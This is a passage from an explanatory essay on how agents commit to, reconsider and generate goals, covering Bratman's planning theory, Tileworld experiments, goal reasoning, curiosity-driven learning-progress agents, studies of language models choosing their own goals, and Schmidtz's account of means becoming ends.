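Dropping a goal also becomes a separate event. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it. The obvious ones are that the agent believes it has achieved the goal or never will. What happens next depends on why the agent had the goal. If the front desk has lost the key, the robot's larger plan has a gap, and the means-end reasoner must find another way into the office. If the agent drops a plan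 that served no larger one, the desire behind it may remain and lead to a new plan when an opportunity comes up.

### Adopting goals from others

The robot will also meet people and machines that want it to do things for them. According to *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi's book *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), an autonomous agent must be able to generate new goals as means to goals it already has. It can also adopt another agent's goal, which means it wants that agent to achieve the goal for as long as it believes the agent wants to.

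According to work on goal adoption, an autonomous agent should take on a goal only if it believes that the goal serves one it already has. Castelfranchi calls this "self-interested goal adoption" in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* and counts it among the properties that give an agent control over its goals. Suppose a cleaning robot asks a delivery robot to hold a door open. The delivery robot agrees if it believes that the cleaner will then clear a corridor the delivery robot needs, and otherwise declines. An agent that follows the rule need not be selfish, because it may already have the goal of helping others.

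The rule depends on what the agent believes, so the cleaner could get its way by lying about the corridor. Castelfranchi therefore proposes a "double filter", which protects an agent's beliefs as well as its goals. He points out that promises and threats cannot change an agent's beliefs. An offer to charge the robot's battery in return for a key gives the robot a reason to fetch the key, but not a reason to believe that a locked door is open.

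The adoption rule is stricter than Bratman's filter, because it requires a new goal to contribute to one of the agent's plans, not just be compatible with them. The rule cannot explain an agent's first goals, since there was nothing yet for them to contribute to. Those goals must come from a designer, or from drives like those some researchers build into agents.

### When reconsidering is worth the cost

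Suppose that the robot has committed itself to getting the key and is halfway to the front desk, so that 0.5 of the trip's cost of 1 is still to pay. It passes a side door that it had not known about. If it tried that door, it would complete the delivery with probability 0.87 and have no further costs. From this point on, the two plans score:

- Carry on to the desk: 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5
- Use the side door: 0.87 × 10 = 8.7

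Switching would gain 0.2, but to find this out the robot has to stop and compare the plans, which uses time and battery worth 0.3. A robot that reconsiders and switches therefore ends up with 8.4, while the committed robot, which keeps going without comparing the plans, gets 8.5. Reconsidering would have been worthwhile only if the side door had offered a chance of success above 0.88.

The robot cannot use this calculation to decide whether to reconsider, because doing the calculation is already reconsidering. It needs a general policy instead. Suppose one side door in five would gain it 1 unit and the rest nothing. Stopping to think about each door would gain it 0.2 units on average and lose it 0.3, so the robot should ignore side doors, even though it will sometimes miss a good one. If half of them would gain it 1 unit, it should stop every time.

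Bratman and colleagues give this job to a "filter override", a quick test that runs alongside the filter. An option that conflicts with the agent's plans normally gets no further, but if it passes the test, the agent weighs it against what it had intended to do. The agent may still decide to keep its original plan. They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it does not, and they illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot that sets off to mend a faulty computer display by replacing the tube:

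| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Caution pays, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repairing it is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | Caution does not pay, because the decision takes longer than it is worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | Caution does not pay |
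| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | Boldness does not pay |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Boldness pays |

Like Rosie in the last row, the delivery robot at the side door does something slightly worse than a known alternative, but it would have done even worse by stopping to find that out. Bratman and colleagues therefore do not count this as a design fault.

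They also argue that no override can get every case right. The less often an override makes Rosie reconsider, the less thought it wastes but the more opportunities it misses. How often Rosie should reconsider depends on the job. If tubes are expensive, it should consider any alternative to fitting a new one, but if one tube is much like another, it should fit the one it brought. An agent might even adjust its own override after noticing that it had wasted time or missed too many opportunities.

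### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world for testing such policies, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide whether to go after them or stay with the hole it has chosen.

Their agent separates the quick test from the full deliberation. The test compares only points, and it reopens the question if a new hole is worth more than the current one by some set amount. In the more elaborate of two versions, deliberation then estimates the value of each hole from its distance as well as its score:

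LV(h) = score(h) / [dist(a, h) + Σᵢ 2 · dist(h, tᵢ)]

Here dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and the sum runs over the tiles needed to fill it, with the distance from the hole to each tile counted twice. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 points, which is 4 steps away and needs one tile 1 step from the hole. Its value is 6 / (4 + 2) = 1. A hole worth 9 points then appears 10 steps away, with its nearest tile 4 steps from it, so its value is 9 / (10 + 8) = 0.5. If the test lets through any hole worth at least 3 points more, the cautious agent stops to work out both values, then carries on as before, having wasted its time.

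Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler Tileworld to find out how the best policy depends on how fast the world changes. Their agents filled a hole just by walking to it, and they reconsidered at fixed times instead of using an override. A cautious agent deliberated at every clock tick, an intermediate agent after a set number of ticks, and a bold agent only after completing its current intention. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

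To see why, suppose that every hole is 10 steps away and that one deliberation takes as long as one step. A bold agent needs 11 units of time for each hole, and an agent that deliberates before every step needs 20. If the holes stay where they are, the bold agent fills nearly twice as many. If they usually vanish within 5 units, the bold agent spends most of its time walking towards holes that no longer exist, while the cautious agent notices at its next step that a hole has gone and can turn towards a closer one. Kinny and Georgeff also found that performance depended on how much information an agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

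These experiments support Bratman's claim that commitment can help a limited agent, but they also show that it helps only in some environments. A timetable is also a crude policy, because it ignores what has changed. Cariani expects that an override that responds to changes would do better, but he has not tested this in a simulation. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a new option is much better in some respect that it can check with almost no effort. For example, the delivery robot can see at once that the side door is closer than the front desk, but it would have to think about whether it is likely to get in that way.

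### Goal reasoning

In all these examples, the agent reconsiders how to do its job but not whether to do it. Researchers on goal reasoning study agents that can also replace the goal they were given. In *Goal Reasoning*, David Aha (2018) recommends this for agents whose operators are not always available and whose designers cannot list the right goal for every situation. One of his examples is an unmanned underwater vehicle, which may be out of contact for weeks among fishing nets, mines and other vehicles. If its designers could list the right goal for every situation in advance, the vehicle would only have to look up its goal.

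Aha's group began with a model called goal-driven autonomy. The planner gives the agent a plan along with a set of expectations about what it will observe after each action. The agent then goes through four steps:

1. Detect a discrepancy. The delivery robot expects a dry corridor and finds water on the floor.
2. Explain it. The robot infers that a pipe has burst.
3. Formulate a goal. The robot forms the goal of alerting the building manager.
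4. Manage the set of goals. The robot decides whether to do this before or after delivering the parcel.

Alerting the manager does not help the robot deliver the parcel. Under the adoption rule, the robot could adopt alerting the manager as a goal only if doing so served another standing goal, such as protecting the building.

The group later added more detail in a model called the Goal Lifecycle. An agent formulates a goal, selects it, generates possible plans for it, commits to one and starts to carry it out. If something goes wrong, the agent can continue, repair the plan, look for another, postpone the goal or drop it. An agent can therefore have a goal for some time before committing to a plan.

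Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a working system of this kind in *Goal Substitution in Response to Surprises*, a paper in Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila's 2013 workshop collection, *Goal Reasoning*. Their agent drives a simulated car through a grid of city streets. It can plan a route, stay in lane and stop for obstacles, and it predicts how the car will respond to the controls. The researchers put a patch of ice at a junction where the car has to turn, then ran the simulation with and without the part of the program that compares predictions with observations.

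Without that part, the agent notices that the car is not turning enough and turns the wheel further, as it normally would to correct its course. This has no effect on ice, and the car crashes into the building on the far corner. With the comparison switched on, the agent recognises that it has lost control, suspends the goal of following the route, and gives priority to regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction the car is moving and brakes. The car misses its turn, slides past the ice and stops safely. The agent then resumes its original goal and plans a new route. It also looks for what was different about the place where it lost control, identifies the ice as a hazard, and drives around the next patch.

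A new plan for the same goal would not have been enough, because any plan for making the turn would have relied on steering, which had stopped working. The program therefore switches to its safety goals when the failed predictions concern the actions it would use to replan.

This demonstration covered one scenario, and the agent generated only a change of priorities, because its designers had already given it the safety goals and the rules for regaining control. That change allowed it to stop instead of crashing. The collection's editors wrote in 2013 that nobody yet had a mature application of goal reasoning. Aha later described tests on simulated and real unmanned vehicles.

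### A formal model of changing goals

Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022), in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, ask how little one has to add to an ordinary planner to let it change its goals. In classical planning, the agent knows the state of the world, its actions have certain results, and nothing else changes while it plans. A function γ gives the state that follows from each action:

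γ(s, a) = s′

The planner looks for a series of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the goal g is true. Nothing in this model can alter g. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues therefore add a second function, β, for changes of goal:

β(g, r, s) = g′

Here r is a "goal refinement", written ⟨PRE, ADD, DEL⟩ for its preconditions, the goals it adds and the goals it deletes. It has the same structure as an action, which has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. The refinement ⟨∅, g, ∅⟩ gives the goal g to an agent that has none, and ⟨g, g′, g⟩ replaces g with g′. When the delivery robot's battery runs low, ⟨deliver, recharge, deliver⟩ replaces its goal of delivering with the goal of recharging.

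The agent also needs to know when to use a refinement. In this model it has invariants, which are conditions it must maintain, such as having at least 20 per cent charge. It keeps its goal as long as all of them are true. If one fails, it checks whether it should adopt a different goal.

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues' main example is an adventure game. The player's character meets another character who wants an item, and a refinement called "fetch-quest" adds the goal that the other character should have it. An ordinary planner can then work out how to find the item, pick it up and hand it over. The player can see everything that matters and every command has a definite result, so an agent may have to change its goals even when nothing is uncertain. They argue that goal reasoning becomes necessary once one drops classical planning's unstated assumption that goals stay the same.

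The invariants fit some cases better than others. A flat battery breaks a condition that the robot has to maintain, but a stranger asking for a lantern in a game breaks no obvious condition. A designer could add the invariant that no request should go unanswered, but then almost any reason for changing a goal could count as a broken invariant. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues present their model as a sketch, without algorithms for choosing refinements.

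They take seriously the doubt that goal reasoning is a separate subject. A planner that finds an action's preconditions unsatisfied already has to generate subgoals and choose which to tackle first. They report that Paredes and Ruml (2017) regard goal-driven autonomy as planning at several levels of abstraction, which would make goal reasoning unnecessary. The program for the driver on the ice had a route goal, some safety goals and a rule for switching between them. Following the route and regaining control could both be seen as means to an unchanging goal of arriving safely, but the program contained no such goal from which it derived the others. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues call a planning problem "closed", because somebody has already supplied the goal, and a goal-driven autonomy problem "open", because the agent has to work out which goals to pursue.

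### Is commitment only a way to save effort?

A defender of expected utility can accept almost all of this. The robot was right to ignore the side door because 8.5 is more than 8.4, and if thinking had not reduced its utility, it should have switched and got 8.7. Its designer sets how readily it reconsiders by choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. On this account, an agent should keep its commitments because doing so maximises expected utility when thinking reduces utility. Cariani concedes that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation reduces utility very little, although he doubts that it will be for open-ended tasks such as conversation or writing a script.

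Some researchers have tried to build this idea into the agent through metareasoning, which treats deliberation as an action with its own expected value. Cariani discusses a Tileworld agent of this kind by Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues. The agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by the estimated number of new holes, and keeps its intention if the result is greater than the distance to its chosen hole. With an average distance of 8, two new holes and a chosen hole 3 steps away, it carries on, because 8 / 2 is more than 3. With four new holes, it would stop to deliberate.

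Cariani doubts that these figures measure the value of deliberating, since they leave out how many points the new holes are worth and whether any are nearby. He thinks that the agent is just running a simple test on its surroundings, and that describing the test as a comparison of expected values adds little.

This is close to Bratman's own position. He holds that people usually keep or reopen their intentions out of "general habits and propensities", without working out whether reconsidering would be worthwhile. Someone who sticks to a plan without thinking about it is rational if the underlying habit is reasonable to have, and Bratman judges habits broadly by their consequences. He therefore agrees with his critic that consequences justify commitment, but he applies this standard to the habit rather than expecting the agent to apply it to each decision. An agent that calculated every time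 whether to reconsider would also have to spend time and effort on those calculations. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent that could always sense when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change would not need to deliberate, because it could take the new option whenever that sense was triggered.

According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of one of his later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman also makes the stronger claim that the requirements on plans are demands of practical rationality. Someone who ignores them, on this view, reasons badly about what to do. This is plausible for the requirement that plans be consistent, but an agent with unlimited time would meet that requirement anyway, since it would choose one best plan for everything. It is less clear why such an agent should need a special reason to give up a plan. If it learned about a better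 door without any effort, it would seem to have no reason to keep going to the front desk. The theatregoer may have promised to meet a friend in New York, but a maximiser can count the friend's disappointment as a reason against switching. The critic therefore seems right about ideal agents, at least when it comes to the stability of plans.

The implications for agents that are not ideal are less clear. In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, John Pollock accepts that expected values are the right tool for evaluating plans, but denies that plans can be compared straightforwardly by them or that a realistic agent can aim to find the best plan. Even the robot's designer can test only a limited number of policies and keep the one that does best.

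The critic and Bratman can agree that the robot should roll past the side door, but predicting its behaviour requires knowing its commitments. An observer who knew only that the side door was worth 8.7 and the key 8.5 would expect the robot to turn aside. To predict that it will go on to the front desk, the observer also has to know that it has already adopted the goal of getting the key and that a side door won't make it reconsider.

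## The view that new goals come from drives and curiosity

The delivery robot's goal of getting the key served its goal of delivering the parcel, which it adopted because someone in the post room told it to. That person presumably had a further reason. If agents adopt every goal for the sake of another goal, the chain of reasons has no beginning, and it is hard to see how anyone came to have goals. Schmidtz lets the chain loop back on itself, but others look for a starting point in something that is not an adopted goal, such as hunger or curiosity.

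### Motivations

*Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, runs into this regress because it counts anything that serves a goal as an agent. A knife is an agent for the person cutting a steak with it, and a cup is an agent while it holds someone's tea. These objects get their goals from somebody else, who must already have had goals. Luck and colleagues stop the regress with autonomous agents, which generate goals from "motivations". A motivation is non-derivative, meaning that the agent does not have it for the sake of anything else. It is also not a goal, because it does not describe a condition to bring about. For example, greed might lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank, but greed itself is not something she can complete.

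In their framework, a motivation has three parts, ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed or can vary. Suppose the delivery robot has a motivation for energy, whose strength rises as the battery runs down, and a motivation for tidiness, whose strength is always 0.4. The energy motivation has a strength of 0.2 in the morning and 0.7 by the afternoon.

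Luck and colleagues mention two rules for turning the strengths of motivations into action. Under one, the robot acts on its strongest motivation, so it tidies in the morning and attends to its battery in the afternoon. Under the other, a motivation has to exceed a threshold before the robot acts on it. If the threshold is 0.6, the robot acts on neither motivation in the morning, and tidiness never produces a goal.

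Once the motivation for energy is in control, the robot searches its stored goals for one that would weaken that motivation, and finds "be at the charging point". It should choose the goals that would best satisfy its motivations, excluding any that it already has or that conflict with its other goals. It may drop an existing goal if doing so would satisfy its motivations better. The motivation for energy weakens as the battery charges.

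This explains how the same corridor can prompt different goals at different times of day, and it gives the robot a first goal that it did not adopt for the sake of another. But the robot only retrieves that goal from a collection that somebody else wrote. The framework covers when a goal becomes active, but not how a goal could get into the collection.

*Creating Complex Goals*, a forum post about Muraven's Goal Dynamics model (2025), proposes an explanation of how people form new goals. Infants start with a few concrete drives, including drives to be near a caregiver and to explore, rather than goals such as earning a doctorate or gaining Instagram followers. No drive stays satisfied for long. An infant who is being held increasingly wants to explore, but once on the floor it increasingly wants to be held again, so going back and forth does not resolve the conflict. The infant may then discover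 that a smile from across the room is nearly as good as being held and leaves it free to explore. Looking for the smile becomes a goal in its own right. Later conflicts produce more abstract goals, such as praise, good grades and acceptance by society. Chance plays a part, so one child may settle on reading and another on sport.

On this account, conflict between old drives creates goals that nobody had before. The post also argues that an artificial agent built this way would be unlikely to become a paperclip maximiser, because any drives it neglected would keep getting stronger. But the post does not describe such an agent, and the argument depends on the agent being unable to switch off a troublesome drive.

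### Agents that set their own practice

Machine-learning researchers have gone further with curiosity, because they can write it as an algorithm. An autotelic agent is a learning agent that invents goals for itself and trains on them. Goal-driven autonomy waits for something to go wrong before it forms a goal, but an autotelic agent sets itself goals even when everything is going to plan. Researchers also call the method intrinsically motivated goal exploration. It works as a loop:

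1. Represent a space of possible goals, for example as sentences or as positions of objects.
2. Sample one goal from the space.
3. Pursue it with a goal-conditioned policy. This is a single program that takes the goal as an input, along with what the agent observes, and chooses actions.
4. Score the result, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. Use the score to improve the policy and to update the estimate of how competent the agent is at that goal.
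6. Return to step 2, and favour the goals at which competence is changing fastest.

The quantity in step 6 is called learning progress. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as the improvement that further practice would bring:

LP(g) = Pₜ₊ₖ(g) − Pₜ(g)

Here Pₜ(g) is the probability that the agent achieves goal g after t episodes of training, and k is the number of further episodes that it spends on g. The agent cannot observe its future competence, so it usually assumes that it will go on improving at the rate it has improved recently. Many systems also ignore the sign, which gives absolute learning progress:

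ALP(g) = |Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g)|

Suppose the delivery robot practises at night, when the building is empty. It chooses a goal at random 15 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the probability that it chooses a goal is proportional to its absolute learning progress on that goal.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | ALP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an ordinary door | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
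| Open a door that is welded shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Call the lift | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 90% |

The robot spends nearly all its time on the lift, the only goal it is getting better at. Once it can call the lift reliably, its progress falls to zero and it moves on. Choosing some goals at random lets it notice if somebody removes the weld. ALP ignores whether success rose or fell, so the robot also returns to goals it is getting worse at. If a stiffer handle cuts its success at the ordinary door from 0.95 to 0.75, ALP for that goal rises to 0.20 and the robot starts practising it again.

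Other systems choose goals of middling difficulty, which is simpler but can trap the agent. If passers-by open a certain door half the time, the robot will always get through it about half the time, and it could go on practising for ever even though its learning progress is zero. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) contrasts the two approaches and notes that learning progress usually measures what an agent can do straight away, not what it could do after adapting to the task.

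People also seem to follow learning progress. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review experiments in which people chose freely among tasks. Participants moved to harder tasks as they improved at easier ones, and they often preferred a task they were getting better at to one they were sure to succeed at.

### Learning progress in a world of 25,000 goals

Gaven and colleagues report that physical robots trained with this method have learned to use tools within a few dozen hours. Their own experiment uses Little-Zoo, a simulated world described entirely in text. The agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, can walk to objects, pick them up and put them down. Some goals need only one object, but growing a lion takes several steps, starting with water and plants, and is impossible if the scene has no water.

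The researchers gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible and only 25 (0.1 per cent) involved growing a carnivore. An agent that samples goals evenly for 500,000 episodes spends about 400,000 of them on impossible goals and about 500 on carnivores.

Estimating learning progress is difficult at this scale because the agent practises each goal so rarely. MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success at a goal. It compares this prediction with an earlier version's, and the difference is the estimated ALP. Since the model makes similar predictions for similar goals, a success at growing one plant also raises its predictions for other plants.

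Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with even sampling and with a method that tracked every goal separately, training with eight random seeds. Only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category of goal. On goals absent from training, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, against 0.53 for separate tracking. Another method learned faster than MAGELLAN, but only because experts had grouped the goals for it and put all the impossible ones together, so it could easily avoid them.

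The experiment shows that learning progress can direct an agent's practice very effectively. It is weaker evidence about how agents invent goals, because the researchers supplied all 25,000 goals and the Little-Zoo agent chose among them, as the robot did from its stored collection.

### Language models as a source of goals

A language model can make an agent's goal space open-ended. *HERAKLES* (2025), which describes a system for keeping goals learnable as they grow more complex, identifies two ways recent work does this. The model can relabel what an agent has already done, so that a failed trip to the front desk becomes a successful example of reaching the lift. It can also write a new goal together with the program that scores it.

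Simply asking a model for goals has given less impressive results. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a model with about four billion parameters a folder of files, a long-term memory and instructions to propose its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect squares, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. It explored the folder only when its prompt encouraged it to, and then often reread the same files. When it failed to record a finished task, it set itself the same task again. Nachkov and colleagues conclude that an agent's own goals are always constrained by its implementation or its prompt.

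*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) criticises systems that propose tasks before exploring. In its method, the agent explores first, so that the skills it trains on suit both its surroundings and its abilities.

Language models choose goals differently from people, even when the list of goals is fixed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. Nobody paid the human players to learn the recipes or told them there would be a test at the end. They guessed right 40 per cent of the time during the game and scored 64 per cent on the test, which covered all six potions.

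GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores dropped on the test. They tended to choose easy potions and repeat the same one, though all they gained was a message that they had succeeded. An agent following learning progress would have moved on once it knew a recipe. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern and was nearly perfect on the test, although its choices varied less than people's did. Asking models to reason step by step or imitate a human participant made little difference overall. The models date from 2025, and Molinaro and colleagues warn that newer ones may behave differently.

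Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested one of these newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, without giving it a menu. They left each of thirteen agents for thirty hours on its own copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task, no reward and no measure of learning progress. A program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Every hour, it reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept its notes.

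The agents climbed hills, built towers and laid out pictures with cubes. One spelled its name, used a ring as a basketball hoop, and tested whether a block flies higher if thrown mid-jump. The block did fly higher, which the researchers had not known about their simulator.

They then gave these agents specific tasks and compared them with thirteen fresh agents. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the fresh ones. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh agents. The height of the tallest single tower differed little between the groups. Both groups used the same underlying model, so the benefit must have come from the notes. When the researchers deleted one agent's notes on how to make extra cubes by throwing the rock, the average number of towers it built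 fell from six to two. Notes could also do harm, as when another agent wrongly recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them. It built taller towers once the researchers erased this note.

This design has no drive strengths or learning-progress formula, so it is less clear where the goals came from. A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file, but all the experienced agents whose skills they tested had it. Like Nachkov's calculators, the towers, bowling and basketball are also things people write a lot about. Training on human text may have given the model both its range of goals and some of its inclination to pursue them. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agents learned things about an unfamiliar world and used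 them later.

### Is curiosity just another utility function?

A defender of the fixed utility function can accept most of this and say that an autotelic agent still maximises one thing, learning, and that its many goals are only means to it. Gaven and colleagues do state a single aim for their agent, which is to maximise its average success over all the goals in the space. In the example of the robot at night, that average is (0.95 + 0 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.48. If more practice with the lift raises its success there to 0.70, the average rises to 0.55, whereas practising on either door changes nothing. A robot that maximised average success would therefore also choose the lift.

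Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out when the two coincide. Their objective, slightly simplified, is the agent's expected performance at the end of training:

J = E[ Σₘ w(m) · P(m; π_N) ]

Here w(m) is the importance of task m, and P(m; π_N) is how well the agent performs it after N decisions about what to practise. Always practising the task with the highest expected learning progress maximises J if three conditions hold: every task is equally important, practising one task has no immediate effect on the others, and it does not change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions often fail. Learning to press a lift button may help the robot use a keypad, and using the keypad may open a room with many new things to learn. Neither benefit is counted in the learning progress on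 the lift button alone.

Pappalardo and colleagues therefore asked a language model, before training began, which tasks would help with which others and what skills would show that the agent was ready for a task. They combined its answers with measured learning progress in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, using 256 goals. In one experiment, only one target goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents trained with the combined method placed a furnace in 79 per cent of attempts, reached the dungeon in 44 per cent and collected 64 pieces of wood in 17 per cent. With learning progress alone, the rates were 0, 2 and 0 per cent, and agents that practised only the target never succeeded.

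The comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because the learning-progress baseline counted only progress on the target and so had no basis for choosing between preliminary goals. When all 256 goals counted equally, the two methods performed about the same for an agent limited to basic actions. For an agent that could reuse its learned skills, the combined method still did better, with an average success rate of 31.3 per cent against 25.5 per cent.

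These results support part of the objection. Researchers can write down a fixed objective that makes sense of an autotelic agent's practice, and the agent can learn more when its choices are brought closer to that objective. But the objective is final competence, not learning progress. The distinction hardly matters if losses count as negative progress, because the gains and losses then add up to the total improvement. It matters a good deal for absolute progress, which counts losses as positive. Suppose the robot's success with the lift goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.5 and up to 0.7 again. It has improved by 0.2, but its absolute progress adds up to 0.6. An agent that maximised absolute progress could do well by forgetting things and relearning them. The robot uses absolute progress only as a rule of thumb for choosing its next exercise, and it does not maximise it, since it samples goals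 in proportion to progress and sometimes at random.

One could also reply that the criterion for generating goals does not determine which goals the agent ends up pursuing. Two robots with the same rule will practise different things if one building has lifts and the other has ramps. The defender can accept this, since they already expect one utility function to produce different subgoals in different places. The reply is more persuasive about how an agent weighs its goals once it has learned to achieve them. Suppose the robot has mastered both delivering parcels and warning the building manager about leaks, but has time for only one. Its learning progress is zero on both, so curiosity gives it no reason to prefer either. Average competence doesn't either, because the robot will be equally skilled whichever it does. A utility function for everything the robot does would need another term,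 and the defender would have to explain where that term came from.

Molinaro and Collins call for a theory of how people select goals, because most theories of learning take goals as given and most experimenters tell participants what to aim for. They argue that goals determine what counts as a reward. In Roald Dahl's *Matilda*, for example, a boy enjoys a stolen piece of chocolate cake, feels sick when his headmistress forces him to eat a whole one, and finishes it with new energy once his schoolmates cheer him on. Similarly, a marathon runner's satisfaction with her time depends on the time she was hoping for.

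Molinaro and Collins suggest treating the choice of a goal like other choices based on value. A student might decide to become a doctor because of the salary, because a parent is one, or because she is making progress in learning about the human body. They acknowledge that this makes the theory circular, since people choose goals by the rewards they expect, and what they find rewarding depends on their goals. They think this circularity may be real and could help explain how interests and habits develop. In addiction, for example, a drug boosts the reward from pursuing it, which makes the person more likely to choose the same goal again.

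If this is right, a person's standard for choosing her next goal depends partly on the goals she has chosen before. The rule by which her standard changes may itself be fixed, as a defender of the fixed utility function could answer, but a utility function has to rank outcomes, and a rule for revising values does not.

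## The view that a goal adopted as a means can become an end in itself

A student who goes into medicine for the salary may find, twenty years later, that she would go on operating even if it paid badly. She first wanted the work as a means and now wants it for its own sake. A planner with a fixed utility function never goes through this change, because it values means only for what they lead to. Schmidtz argues that people can go through it rationally, and that ordinary reasoning about means and ends is enough to explain how.

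### Kate's career

His main example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but knows she wants to do something. She wants to settle on a career, and eventually decides on surgery. She goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery as an end in itself.

Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a maieutic end, a goal that a person achieves by coming to have other goals. The word refers to midwifery, and people have used it to describe Socrates' teaching, which helped students give birth to ideas they already half had. Finding a spouse and choosing a subject at university are maieutic ends too. The drive to achieve them can be painful, and many students who hardly know what they want would still rather settle on something than leave that part of their lives empty.

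Schmidtz argues that surgery can be a final end for Kate even if she chose it in order to settle on a career. She now pursues it for its own sake, which is enough to make it a final end, however she came to have it. He thinks the objection that a goal chosen as a means cannot be a final end confuses choosing a goal with pursuing it. His own example is his love of writing, which he may have cultivated partly because it would help him get a job at a research university. If he could write only for that reason, there would be no chance of his still wanting to write after he retired, which he finds hard to believe.

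The critic might still object that choosing something as a final end just is judging it to be good in itself, so that judgement must also be the ground for choosing it. Schmidtz doubts this, and treats it as a claim about human psychology that nobody can settle by looking at the meanings of the words. Adopting a goal often changes how a person feels about it, as the lukewarm student who chose philosophy expected it would.

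### Why the new goal outlasts the old one

Suppose instead that Kate becomes a surgeon purely for the prestige. Surgery is then a mere means, so it loses its point if she stops caring about prestige.

Settling on a career is different, because Kate achieves that goal when she commits herself to surgery and then no longer pursues it. Surgery still has a point for her, since she never operated on people in order to settle on a career. She would have the old goal again only if she gave up surgery and longed for something new. She can still value having a career without this being one of her goals, just as Schmidtz values a car that is safely parked.

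Kate's case also differs from the two-mile run that is a form of exercise. The runner is exercising for the whole run, but by the time Kate sits in an anatomy lecture, she has chosen a career and is no longer trying to choose one.

### Three models of where the chain ends

If Kate chose surgery for the sake of a further goal, one can ask where that goal came from. In Schmidtz's account, her goals are connected as follows:

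1. She studies anatomy in order to become a surgeon.
2. She pursues surgery for its own sake, but by choosing it she achieved her goal of settling on a career.
3. Settling on a career was one way of finding something to live for, which Schmidtz calls the overarching maieutic end. Finding a spouse is another way.
4. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, which improves her chances of surviving.
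5. Surviving allows her to go on being a surgeon.

His first model stops at step 3 and takes only one final end as given, the goal of finding something to live for. This is already an advance on the usual account of means and ends, which takes every final end as given. The second model adds step 4 and takes survival as given instead. Biology gives nearly everyone that goal, but the will to survive varies in strength, even within one life, and depends partly on what a person has chosen to do. Someone with nothing to live for may gradually stop caring whether she lives. The third model therefore adds step 5, which closes the circle by giving Kate a reason to want to survive, a goal that began as an instinct.

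Schmidtz uses Ulysses to explain why a desire to survive can start this process when most desires cannot. If Ulysses expects the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, he just plans to eat something else, but if he expects them to take away his desire to survive, he binds himself to the mast, because he wants to survive whether or not he will still want to at the time. Giving up broccoli is like Ronya giving up cake, which didn't mean she had failed at anything, whereas survival is a goal that its owner has reason to protect. Other desires could also start the process, such as a desire to be happy or to avoid boredom. A person who wants only to be happy still has to find something else to care about, since otherwise she would have nothing to be happy about.

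The overarching end of finding things to live for creates a difficulty. Kate stops trying to settle on a career once she has one, but she may never stop looking for things to live for. Perhaps she pursues surgery, and loves her husband, as a means to that end. Schmidtz answers by imagining that her husband dies. If her devotion to him were only a way of having someone to live for, it would now serve no purpose, and she should drop it and look for somebody else, but she can't. She may remember saying that there were plenty of other possible partners, but now she misses him in particular, and it may be a long time before anyone else could take his place. She would also have had less to live for if her love had depended on how much it gave her to live for, so she had a reason to let it become independent of that purpose.

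### Does the circle justify anything?

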